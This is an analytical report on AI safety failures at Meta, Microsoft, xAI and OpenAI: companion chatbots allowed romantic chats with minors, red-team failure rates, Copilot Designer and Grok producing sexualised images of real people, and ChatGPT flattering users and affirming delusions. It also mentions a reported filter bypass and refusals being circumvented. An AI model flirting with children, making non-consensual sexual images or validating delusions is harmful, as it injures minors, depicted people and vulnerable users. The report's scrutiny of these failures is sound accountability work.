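DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes the main messages. They concern the danger that an adult might create a romantic companion that poses as a minor, and the separate danger that a real teenager might have a romantic or sexual conversation with a companion.

In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create and market a product that gave adults underage romantic companions. Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such companions because "it sexualizes minors".

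Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global policy until early 2025, thought the company's approach was unwise and feared that teenagers might use companions mainly for sexual conversation. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked, adding that society would inevitably react badly. Practitioners told Deng and colleagues that reputation is one of the arguments that can win leaders over, but it doesn't seem to have been enough here.

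The filing relies on other people's accounts of the views of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and contains nothing he wrote. In February 2024 an unnamed employee told colleagues that Zuckerberg wanted to block sexually "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that he thought adults should not be able to use underage characters for romance. If this account is accurate, Zuckerberg had accepted Sinha's and Davis's main point.

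A summary of a meeting on 20 February, however, says he wanted Meta to present its policy in terms of "choice and non-censorship", to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations about sex. The published quotations do not show which proposal he found too restrictive. The summary has little bearing on children if he meant only the rules for adults, but if he also meant the rules for teenagers, he was weakening a child-safety proposal. Some OpenAI staff had defended Replika in 2020 on similar grounds of personal freedom, but the argument is much weaker for a 14-year-old than for an adult.

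In March, one employee wrote to another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" (the generative AI features), but that the GenAI group's leaders had pushed back, "stating Mark decision". The same exchange mentions work on romance chatbots that users under 18 would be allowed to use.

This evidence is third-hand, since Zuckerberg would have told the group's leaders, who told the employee, who told a colleague. Managers sometimes invoke the chief executive to end an argument. But the employee had no obvious reason to mislead a colleague in private, and Meta's spokesman did not deny the refusal in the replies Reuters quoted.

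The refusal to give parents a switch to turn companions off is the hardest to defend of the decisions described in the messages. The switch would not have affected adults' conversations, and it would have given parents a choice, so a belief in choice was a poor reason to refuse it. The published messages contain no other reason. However, the switch would have helped only teenagers whose parents knew about it and used it. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, about 19 months after the exchange.

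### The state's inference and Meta's reply

The state inferred from these documents that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable guardrails against sexually exploitative conversations with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the attorney general was "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said that even the selected documents clearly showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not get explicit AIs and that adults should not be able to create underage AIs for romance.

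Stone is right about that direction, and the state's summary leaves it out. The state has the stronger argument on parental controls if the employee's account is accurate. The published messages do not fully support its broader claim that Zuckerberg drove the rejection of safety advice in general, because they show him agreeing with some of the advice and refusing some. The state chose which documents to file, but Meta holds the rest and has not published a fuller set that supports its own reading.

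Both sides also rely heavily on the word "explicit", but a company can forbid explicit conversations with teenagers and still let a chatbot tell a 15-year-old that it loves her.

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included overtly sexualised underage characters and would engage in sexual role-play with users of any age. Either finding would breach a limit that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly set a year earlier. The Journal also reported that he had wanted looser limits, while a spokesperson denied that Meta had overlooked protections for children and teenagers, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. Meta may not have turned his direction into rules, or it may have had rules that the chatbots broke.

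### The content standards

Reuters revealed some of the rules on 14 August 2025 in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*. It had obtained an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its products. A contractor rating sample answers would presumably have passed anything the standards allowed, and the model would have learned from those ratings.

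Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards, according to the report on Global News. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes the standards as making it acceptable to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation but unacceptable to describe sexual actions to a child during role-play. The standards also let a chatbot describe a child in terms that showed the child was attractive. One example concerned an eight-year-old, according to The Decoder.

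The document included a caveat that its standards did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" answers. Rules of this kind set the worst answer a reviewer should accept, so permitting an answer does not instruct the chatbot to give it. But the rules should still exclude unacceptable answers, and they did not exclude flirting with children.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters sent its questions, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children, Horwitz reported. Stone said such content was inconsistent with Meta's policies and that the company should never have allowed it. Another representative told Engadget that the passages were hypothetical examples, not policy. Meta later changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers, along with conversations about self-harm.

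Meta called the passages an error. A stray bad example could slip into a document that long, but these passages followed a distinction in the standards, which allowed romance but not sexual description. Zuckerberg had reportedly made much the same distinction in February 2024, when he objected to "explicit" conversations. No published document links his objection to the standards, but the resemblance makes an error less likely.

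The approvals are troubling in a different way from the events at Google or OpenAI. Google launched Bard even though its reviewers judged it unready, whereas at Meta, the lawyers, policy staff and ethicist whose job included catching such a rule approved it. Human reviewers can evidently miss or accept what most outsiders would immediately reject. This weakens one objection to Meta's plan to automate most of its product risk reviews.

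People outside Meta had also raised the issue before the company released its companions. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta in 2023 about the dangers of chatbots for young users, and after the Reuters report he again urged the company to keep minors off them, according to a letter from his office. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, tested Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and judged it an unacceptable risk for teenagers. It found that the assistant regularly failed teenagers in crisis and gave parents no way to monitor or block their conversations.

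### The test results shown at trial

In February 2026 the jury in Santa Fe saw results from Meta's own red teaming, in a report dated 6 June 2025. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who had read Meta's documents as the state's expert witness, presented them. Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* gives the failure rates for three categories:

- child sexual exploitation: 66.8%
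- sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate: 63.6%
- suicide and self-harm: 54.8%

An answer counted as a failure if it violated Meta's content policies. McCoy testified that, given the severity of some of the conversations, he would not want anyone under 18 exposed to them.

Axios first reported that Meta's chatbots "fail to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time". The figure comes from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers. It measures how often the chatbots failed under that pressure, though the wording could be misread as the share of teenagers' conversations that went wrong. The failure rate is useful to know because some teenagers and some predators will apply the same pressure.

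The first report did not include the number of scenarios tested. If 66.8% is a simple proportion, Meta must have run at least 184 in that category, because no smaller number produces that percentage. With 184 scenarios, chance alone would typically shift the result by no more than about seven percentage points either way, so the high rate is unlikely to be due to a small sample. The testers' prompts matter more than the sample size, but they are not public.

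It is also unclear which version of the policies the testers applied. In June 2025 Meta had not yet withdrawn the passages about romance with children. If the testers used that version, a chatbot that flirted with a child would have passed.

The main objection to the original reading is that the product had never been released. Meta had not replied when Axios first published, and Axios later changed the headline to *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). If Meta tested a product, saw it fail and kept it from the public, the figures are evidence that the warning worked. McCoy had said that such tests "should definitely" take place before a launch, especially one involving minors, and on the corrected account Meta did test this product before any launch.

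But teenagers were already using Meta's other chatbots. AI Studio, which lets people make their own chatbots, had been open to the broader public since July 2024. The test results would be relevant to those chatbots if they shared a model or filters with the unreleased product, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether they did.

### Meta suspends teenagers' access

Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, the week before the filing became public. It told Engadget that it was pausing access "completely until the updated version is ready", and that the new version would include the parental controls it had promised in October. Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026) reported that the suspension applied worldwide and coincided with the start of the New Mexico trial. Facing a jury on child safety gave Meta an obvious reason to act then,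 though it could also have been telling the truth about the controls.

The suspension covered only Meta's AI characters. Teenagers were evidently still using the general assistant, because in April Meta announced that parents would be able to see what their children discussed with its AI. Meta is not known to have publicly announced that it has restored teenagers' access to the characters. It suspended them for under-18s after about two years on the market, to add a safeguard that its staff had reportedly requested near the beginning.

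### The verdict and the judge's order

Meta mainly argued at trial that it had been open about the risks. Its lawyer told jurors that the company had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards. On 24 March the jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times. The penalty came to $375 million, at the maximum of $5,000 for each violation.

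The jurors had to decide how many people under 18 had used Meta's platforms without proper information about the risks, so their verdict was not a finding that chatbots had injured anyone. The chatbot evidence may have influenced them, but nobody can separate its effect from that of six weeks of testimony about predators and addictive design.

Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares. He ruled on 6 August that it had. The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treatment. Most of the 68 pages concern Instagram and Facebook. Biedscheid's one-paragraph factual finding on chatbots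 relies on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, that adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised interactions. Biedscheid cited neither the red-teaming results nor the messages about Zuckerberg.

He was scathing about one of Meta's arguments. The company had spent much of the case describing how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet he wrote that it "expressed exasperated surprise" that users did not use its chatbots as intended. He considered it reasonable to expect that some users would use them mischievously or maliciously and hurt themselves or others. By this reasoning, a company has to test a companion for misuse as well as for intended use.

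He ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. The second requirement is close to what Sinha and Davis had wanted in early 2024.

The order has several weaknesses.

- Meta must know who is under 18. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe for adolescents, but federal privacy law limited what he could order for the youngest users. Where Meta suspects that a user is under 18 and can't estimate an exact age, it must treat the user as a minor until the user proves otherwise. Such estimates go wrong, as OpenAI has found with its own age-prediction software.
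- WhatsApp may fall outside it. The judge wrote that his orders apply to Facebook and Instagram and not to WhatsApp, because WhatsApp doesn't recommend strangers or content to teenagers. That reasoning has nothing to do with chatbots, and Common Sense Media found that teenagers could reach Meta AI through WhatsApp too.
- It sets no measurable standard. Biedscheid required Meta to improve its detection of new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% over the period, but he did not define a "romantic" interaction or say how Meta must test for one. Read literally, an order to "prevent" such conversations makes a single failure a breach.
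- It deals only with romance and sex. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to depend on it, or handles a suicidal message badly, would not break it.

The judge also refused the state's request for a child safety monitor, finding the proposed job too vague. Meta must instead report to the court twice a year, and the state can return to court if it thinks Meta has disobeyed.

The measures last five years, but that period is paused during any appeal if Meta posts a bond. Meta said in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) that it would appeal and that the claims against it misrepresented the facts. It may have an argument against the order on chatbots. Biedscheid did not order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, partly because such changes would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability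 for what their users post. He did not explain why the order on chatbots raised no similar problem. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, had told Reuters that a company that lets users post troubling content is in a different position from one that produces it. Her distinction helps the state on Section 230, since a chatbot's words are not a user's post, but it is less helpful against a free speech objection.

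### The national settlement and chatbots

On 26 August 2026, eight days into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled a separate case that most of the other states had brought. Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Associated Press, 2026) reported the agreement, and *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge approved it the same day. The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Officials have given different totals for the payment. New Jersey's attorney general put it at between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, according to PPC Land.

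The settlement does not appear to regulate chatbots. None of the main terms listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) mentions them. In *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, Gioino (2026) quotes Torrez, whose state was not a party, as having hoped that a national deal would include New Mexico's "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". Torrez still called the settlement real progress.

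| | New Mexico judgment | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic or sexualised chatbot conversations with minors | Meta must prevent them | Not among the published terms |
| Time limit for users under 18 | 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram | Two hours a day by default, which a parent can lift |
| Outside checks | Reports to the court twice a year, no monitor | An independent auditor for five years |
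| Money | $942 million, including the jury's penalty | Up to about $17 billion over ten years |
| Status | Meta has said it will appeal | Approved on 26 August 2026 |

Some of the general terms might still affect chatbots. They bar Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, which could cover a false claim about a companion, and a teenager who has used up two hours on Instagram may lose access to any chatbot inside it. But the auditor has no published rule on chatbots to enforce, and no auditor checks Meta's compliance in the state that does have such a rule.

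The omission is less surprising because the states sued in 2023, before Meta released its companions, over Instagram and Facebook features that they said drove compulsive use. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) describes the deal as resolving the violations alleged in that complaint. The states may therefore have kept the right to sue over chatbots. PPC Land reports that the judgment also preserves claims from state investigations named in a letter by Colorado's attorney general. The letter is not attached, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those investigations concerns companions.

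Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said on the day of the settlement that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, 2026). Torrez was already working with New Mexico legislators on two child-safety and consumer-protection bills that would extend to chatbots (Fortune, 2026). Under the published terms of the settlement, Meta could restore its AI characters for teenagers in the other states whenever it judged the new version ready.

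## Image generators at Microsoft and xAI

Image generators can harm people who have never used them, unlike a teenager who chooses to open a companion chatbot. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told PBS that users can make sexual pictures of people who have no account. An A/B test may record that a man liked the picture he requested, but it doesn't measure the effect on the woman in it. The argument that adults should be free to choose doesn't justify this harm, because she didn't choose to be in the picture.

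### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

In March 2023, Microsoft launched Copilot Designer, which makes pictures from written descriptions and later ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3 model. Shane Jones, a Microsoft software engineering lead who did not work on the product, began testing it that November, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Engineer Warns Company's AI Tool Creates Violent, Sexual Images, Ignores Copyrights*.

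He reported finding what he considered a way past some of DALL·E 3's filters. He also reported that Copilot Designer sometimes answered innocent requests with harmful content, such as half-dressed women in unrelated scenes. Other pictures showed teenagers with assault rifles or children drinking.

The table lists each recipient of his warning in turn. Its main sources are his letters, including *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), and what he told the technology news site GeekWire.

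| Date | Where Jones took the warning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | His managers, then Microsoft's security incident system | Security staff closed the case the same day and suggested OpenAI's website |
| 9 December | OpenAI's website | He received no reply |
| 14 December | A public letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3 | His manager said Microsoft's legal department demanded its removal, and he deleted it |
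| 30 January 2024 | Members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general | He met Senate committee staff in February |
| 14 February | A post to Microsoft's staff | It received more than 70,000 views |
| 6 March | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a committee of Microsoft's board | The FTC confirmed receipt |

The security staff had a reason to close Jones's case, since they watched for attacks on Microsoft's network and accounts. But they did not pass his report to colleagues who handled harmful AI output. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI handled such reports through an email address that reached five people. Jones wrote that the office gave him no tracking number or date for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer also told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product team.

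Microsoft sent Jones to OpenAI, which made sense for a fault in DALL·E 3, and said one of its senior product leaders had also forwarded his report. But Jones said in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) that ChatGPT used the same model and its safeguards already dealt with many of the problems. If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed many of them itself.

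Jones said the legal department never explained its demand. Microsoft's public statement suggests that the company wanted to test his concerns before he raised them publicly. That would be a fair reason to keep the details of an unfixed flaw secret, but his LinkedIn letter did not explain how to exploit the flaw.

Microsoft and OpenAI told GeekWire that they had investigated and that Jones's technique did not bypass their safety filters. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer his other complaint, that innocent requests could produce sexual pictures without anyone trying to bypass a filter. OpenAI had already disclosed that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes did this, especially in pictures of women. Jones sent the board committee more than 200 examples, which show that the safeguards could fail. He gave no failure rate, so the committee could not tell from the examples how often an ordinary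 user would see such a picture.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft made its first known change in late January 2024, after sexually explicit fakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group that used Microsoft's tool among others. Microsoft said it was unclear where the images came from but that it had strengthened its safety systems "out of extreme caution". Jones called the fakes an example of the abuse he had feared, though there is no public evidence that their makers used the flaw he had found.

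Microsoft made the second change within two days of Jones's letters to the FTC and the board, after CNBC had also published his findings. By 8 March the tool blocked several requests CNBC had described, including those for children with assault rifles, and warned users that they could lose access for repeated violations. *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (The Decoder, 2024) reported that the tool still produced violent crash scenes. According to Neowin, Microsoft told CNBC that it was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments", so the fixes may already have been under way, but Jones had complained internally about the rifle pictures at least three weeks earlier.

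Jones had wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it was safer. When the company refused, he suggested that it at least warn users and change the Android app's rating from "Everyone" to "Mature 17+". Microsoft had done neither by 6 March. Changing the rating would have been easy and would have helped parents, though it would not have helped someone in Swift's position. Microsoft could also have withdrawn only part of the product, as Google had just done when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, although Google acted after a public outcry over how Gemini depicted race.

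Microsoft described its "robust internal reporting channels" as the proper place for concerns like Jones's. According to *Shane Jones*, a case study by the whistleblower support group AIWI, the company also said it had arranged for him to meet staff working on responsible AI. Jones agrees that he met the managers responsible for Copilot Designer, but by his account nobody had to make a decision on his report and tell him the result. AIWI found no public sign that the FTC or the board had acted on his requests. It lists him as still working at Microsoft, and he told GeekWire that he would seek legal protection as a whistleblower if he needed it.

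### What staff warned about at X and xAI

xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which is built into X, the social network that Elon Musk bought in 2022. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, acquired xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. The fullest account of the internal warnings is a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. They drew on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of the two companies, some of them anonymous.

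Two people told the reporters that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X usually looked for child abuse images by checking pictures against a database of known ones, which would not catch newly generated images. The safety teams also struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI. In June 2025, a post on X about Grok's edits of real women's photos received more than 27 million views, so management could have learned of the problem from its own site by then.

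xAI was meanwhile loosening its rules. It had once told staff to skip sexual material when they labelled data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 that had changed, and one worker on the image generator said that labelling AI-made nudes was now allowed. The same person often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. That is one person's impression, but other staff had seen troubling requests too. In Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire*, 12 workers describe large amounts of explicit material, including requests for child sexual abuse images.

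Siddiqui and colleagues reported that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. This is the number most often quoted about xAI's safety staffing, but it counts only the team that dealt with major harms such as cyberweapons, which xAI's published framework also covers. A few senior leaders for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour were responsible for dealing with other widespread harms. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving. Siddiqui and colleagues don't give their reasons, so the departures aren't evidence of a protest, but xAI was left with fewer people to object just as it was adding its editing tools to X.

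Accounts of Musk's view are second-hand. Two people said he promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which records how long people talk to Grok. Ashley St. Clair, who is in a custody dispute with him over their child, said he would show her messages telling engineers to make Grok more "based". Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* relays a claim that he told a staff meeting he was "really unhappy" about limits on the image generator. OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also reports former employees' claims that he encouraged weaker safeguards. These accounts agree, but none shows that the warnings from X's safety teams reached him.

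### The "undressing" pictures

In December 2025, xAI let anyone with an X account edit pictures with Grok. Users soon asked it to put real women into tiny bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

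The estimate for children is less certain than the total because children appeared in fewer than 1% of the images. If the researchers had mistaken one adult in 200 for a child, that error would account for about 15,000 of the 23,000 images, leaving about 8,000.

Musk said he knew of no "naked underage images" made by Grok. His statement is consistent with the estimate, which also counted children in sexualised poses or clothing. He added that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, though "adversarial hacking" might sometimes get around its refusals. But many of the images that shocked people showed adults, and in many places the law on such images was weak or unclear.

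xAI itself said little. An apology attributed to Grok circulated in early January, but a user had prompted the chatbot to write it, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology* (2026) pointed out. Musk, xAI and X did not answer the questions that Siddiqui and colleagues sent them. In November 2026 the company maintained that it had acted promptly once it learned of the misuse, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. If X's safety teams did warn management before the December launch, the company knew of the danger well before it acted.

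On 9 January the company limited image replies from Grok's X account to paying subscribers. Over the next few days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations. On 14 January the company announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

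This reduced the number of such pictures on X, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make them in the separate Grok app. In February, nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, and it sometimes complied even when they said that the person had not consented. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok still hosted explicit fakes in June.

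### Investigations and lawsuits at the end of 2026

Almost a year after the pictures appeared, most of the official cases were still open.

| Authority | Subject | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, UK | Whether X protected people from illegal content | Evidence gathered by October, no provisional finding |
| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Undecided |
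| Canada's privacy commissioner | Use of people's images | Found in June that Grok had broken privacy law |
| Virginia and Oregon | Consumer protection | Sued on 23 November, the first US states to do so |
| New Mexico | Sexual images of real children in the state | Had sued Musk and his companies by 1 December |

More than a dozen people had also sued over pictures of themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX*. In Britain, the MP Jess Asato brought a similar claim. The company argued that obviously fictitious AI images cannot breach anyone's privacy. That defence does not address much of the harm, because a picture can humiliate someone even when everybody knows it is fake.

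New Mexico's case could reveal the most about the internal warnings. The state alleges that the company ignored them, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). The allegation is unproven, but the state's earlier lawsuit against Meta made employees' messages public, and this one might too.

EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of the three reports X had filed assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. One report rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough related to it. The EU has since banned AI systems that undress people without consent, effective 2 December 2026, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*.

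### Why the changes came from outside

Jones had many places to take his warning, but Copilot Designer was already on sale and he had no part in decisions about it. Microsoft could have fixed this by giving each report a number, a deadline and a person responsible for it. xAI had a short chain of command, and Musk was constantly in the office, so its handful of safety staff could in principle have had a decision from him within minutes. But that access would have helped only if Musk was willing to accept limits, and a larger safety team would have had the same difficulty. xAI also had a commercial reason to hesitate over limits, since average daily downloads of Grok in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same period of December.

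At both companies, the known fixes followed publicity or official pressure and were shaped by it. Microsoft blocked requests that a broadcaster had just published. In January, X announced restrictions on pictures of people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal". Ofcom (2026) took some of the credit for the British restrictions. It said it had no power to investigate the separate Grok service over illegal images, but after discussions the company limited pictures of real people there. The company later stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with users in the UK. Ofcom has an interest in showing that its work is effective, but limits that apply only in the UK are hard to explain without its involvement.

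xAI's block on pornographic images in the Grok app applies to people with UK internet addresses, so it would not stop someone in another country from making a sexual picture of a woman in Britain.

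## Warnings after release: ChatGPT users in distress or planning violence

Unlike the women in Grok's pictures, people harmed by a chatbot may not know they have been harmed, and some write to thank the company. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar".

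OpenAI should not have needed the emails to find suicidal or delusional users, but its investigators were not yet searching conversations for them. The emails were also a skewed sample, because they came from people who were pleased with the chatbot and well enough to write to a chief executive.

### What the wellbeing studies found

By that spring, OpenAI's researchers had already scanned conversations for emotion, to measure how common such talk was rather than to find people in danger. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to run automated analysis over more than 3 million conversations and survey more than 4,000 users. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. Their work shows that OpenAI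 could search for distress on a large scale before it decided to do so.

The other half of the project was a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes how 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, exchanging more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned them at random to text or voice and to one of three kinds of conversation topic. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

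Participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, so any difference between the groups was probably due to the voice. Phang and colleagues call the effects of voice "highly nuanced" and dependent on a person's initial emotional state and total time spent using the chatbot, which is less definite than the newspaper's report that voice made no difference.

The best-known finding is that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but it is much weaker evidence of cause and effect. Participants chose how long to talk to ChatGPT each day, so on this question the trial is no better than a survey. Losing a job during the month, for example, may have made someone lonelier and also led them to use ChatGPT more. The trial also can't show how the heaviest users would have fared without ChatGPT, because every participant used it.

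A better test would set a daily time limit for a randomly chosen half of a group of heavy users and compare how they did with the rest. OpenAI could try something similar by varying the break reminders it now shows during long sessions. Even without such a test, the correlation was useful to the company, because very heavy use is an easily measured sign that a person may be doing badly, whether it causes the problem or results from it.

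### How many users were in distress

After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI estimated how many users were in trouble. It wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and looked for those signs in a sample of real conversations. The table gives the estimates OpenAI published that October and its test scores for the August and October versions of GPT-5. The last column comes from clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o.

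| Possible signs | Users in a given week | Good answers, August GPT-5 | Good answers, October GPT-5 | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The three groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

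OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved. It had accepted some false alarms to catch more real cases. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,400 would produce a figure of 0.07% even if nobody on ChatGPT was psychotic or manic. Missed cases would lower the estimate. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the rate of false alarms or of missed cases.

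Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5 to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. That range describes people who might be vulnerable, so it doesn't contradict an estimate of how many show signs in one week. None of these figures measures how much distress ChatGPT causes, since many of the 560,000 would have been ill anyway. The reporters' own count is much smaller but more relevant to that question. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

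### What OpenAI changed

In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave an internal talk about protecting vulnerable users. Colleagues told him afterwards about their own families and friends, and some offered to help. Two months later GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model. OpenAI said GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. But on a harder test the company built that autumn, the August version of GPT-5 gave fully acceptable answers to only 27% of the prompts about psychosis and similar conditions.

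The jump from 27% to 92% probably overstates the later improvement, because OpenAI built its new tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. A test made up of one model's worst cases will make its successor look better than it is, since the successor may have different weak points. The clinicians' comparisons with GPT-4o are a more realistic guide.

Outside researchers also found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used another AI model to play a user with conspiracy theories, symptoms of mania or eccentric scientific ideas. Research assistants pasted that model's messages into ChatGPT for 20 turns and graded every answer. GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, such as flattering the user or treating a delusion as true. GPT-5 still flattered people and seldom contradicted them.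 The audit used only 14 opening prompts for each model, and its two human graders agreed only moderately.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that results depend on whether a model is tested through the API or the public app. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API. GPT-5 behaved worse in the app, though the difference was smaller. Most researchers test through the API because it is cheaper, so they may be measuring behavior that ordinary users never see.

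In the autumn of 2025, after a bereaved family sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can't read the conversations, but the company may alert them if its software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress. OpenAI also began switching sensitive conversations to safer models.

Nick Turley sent his "Code Orange" message in October, the same month as the safety update. The message was linked to a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman had just announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". No published evidence shows that staff weakened a safeguard to reach the goal, but it rewarded the kind of heavy use that OpenAI's own research had linked to the worst outcomes. The company could also have set a limit on very heavy use, but is not known to have done so.

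Making a chatbot safer doesn't always make it less popular. When OpenAI later gave ChatGPT short notes about earlier signs of danger, it found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the notes. GPT-4o was a harder case because some users loved the qualities that made it risky. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day when OpenAI retired it in February 2026, though the shares in the table are also tiny.

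### ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media tested it with more than 4,000 prompts and urged the company to keep teenagers off ChatGPT altogether (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). The chatbot generally refused to help with suicide, self-harm or eating disorders and would not engage in sexual role-play. It was worse at noticing when a teenager needed help, and failed to suggest a crisis service in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should have. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, testers could discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering an alert.

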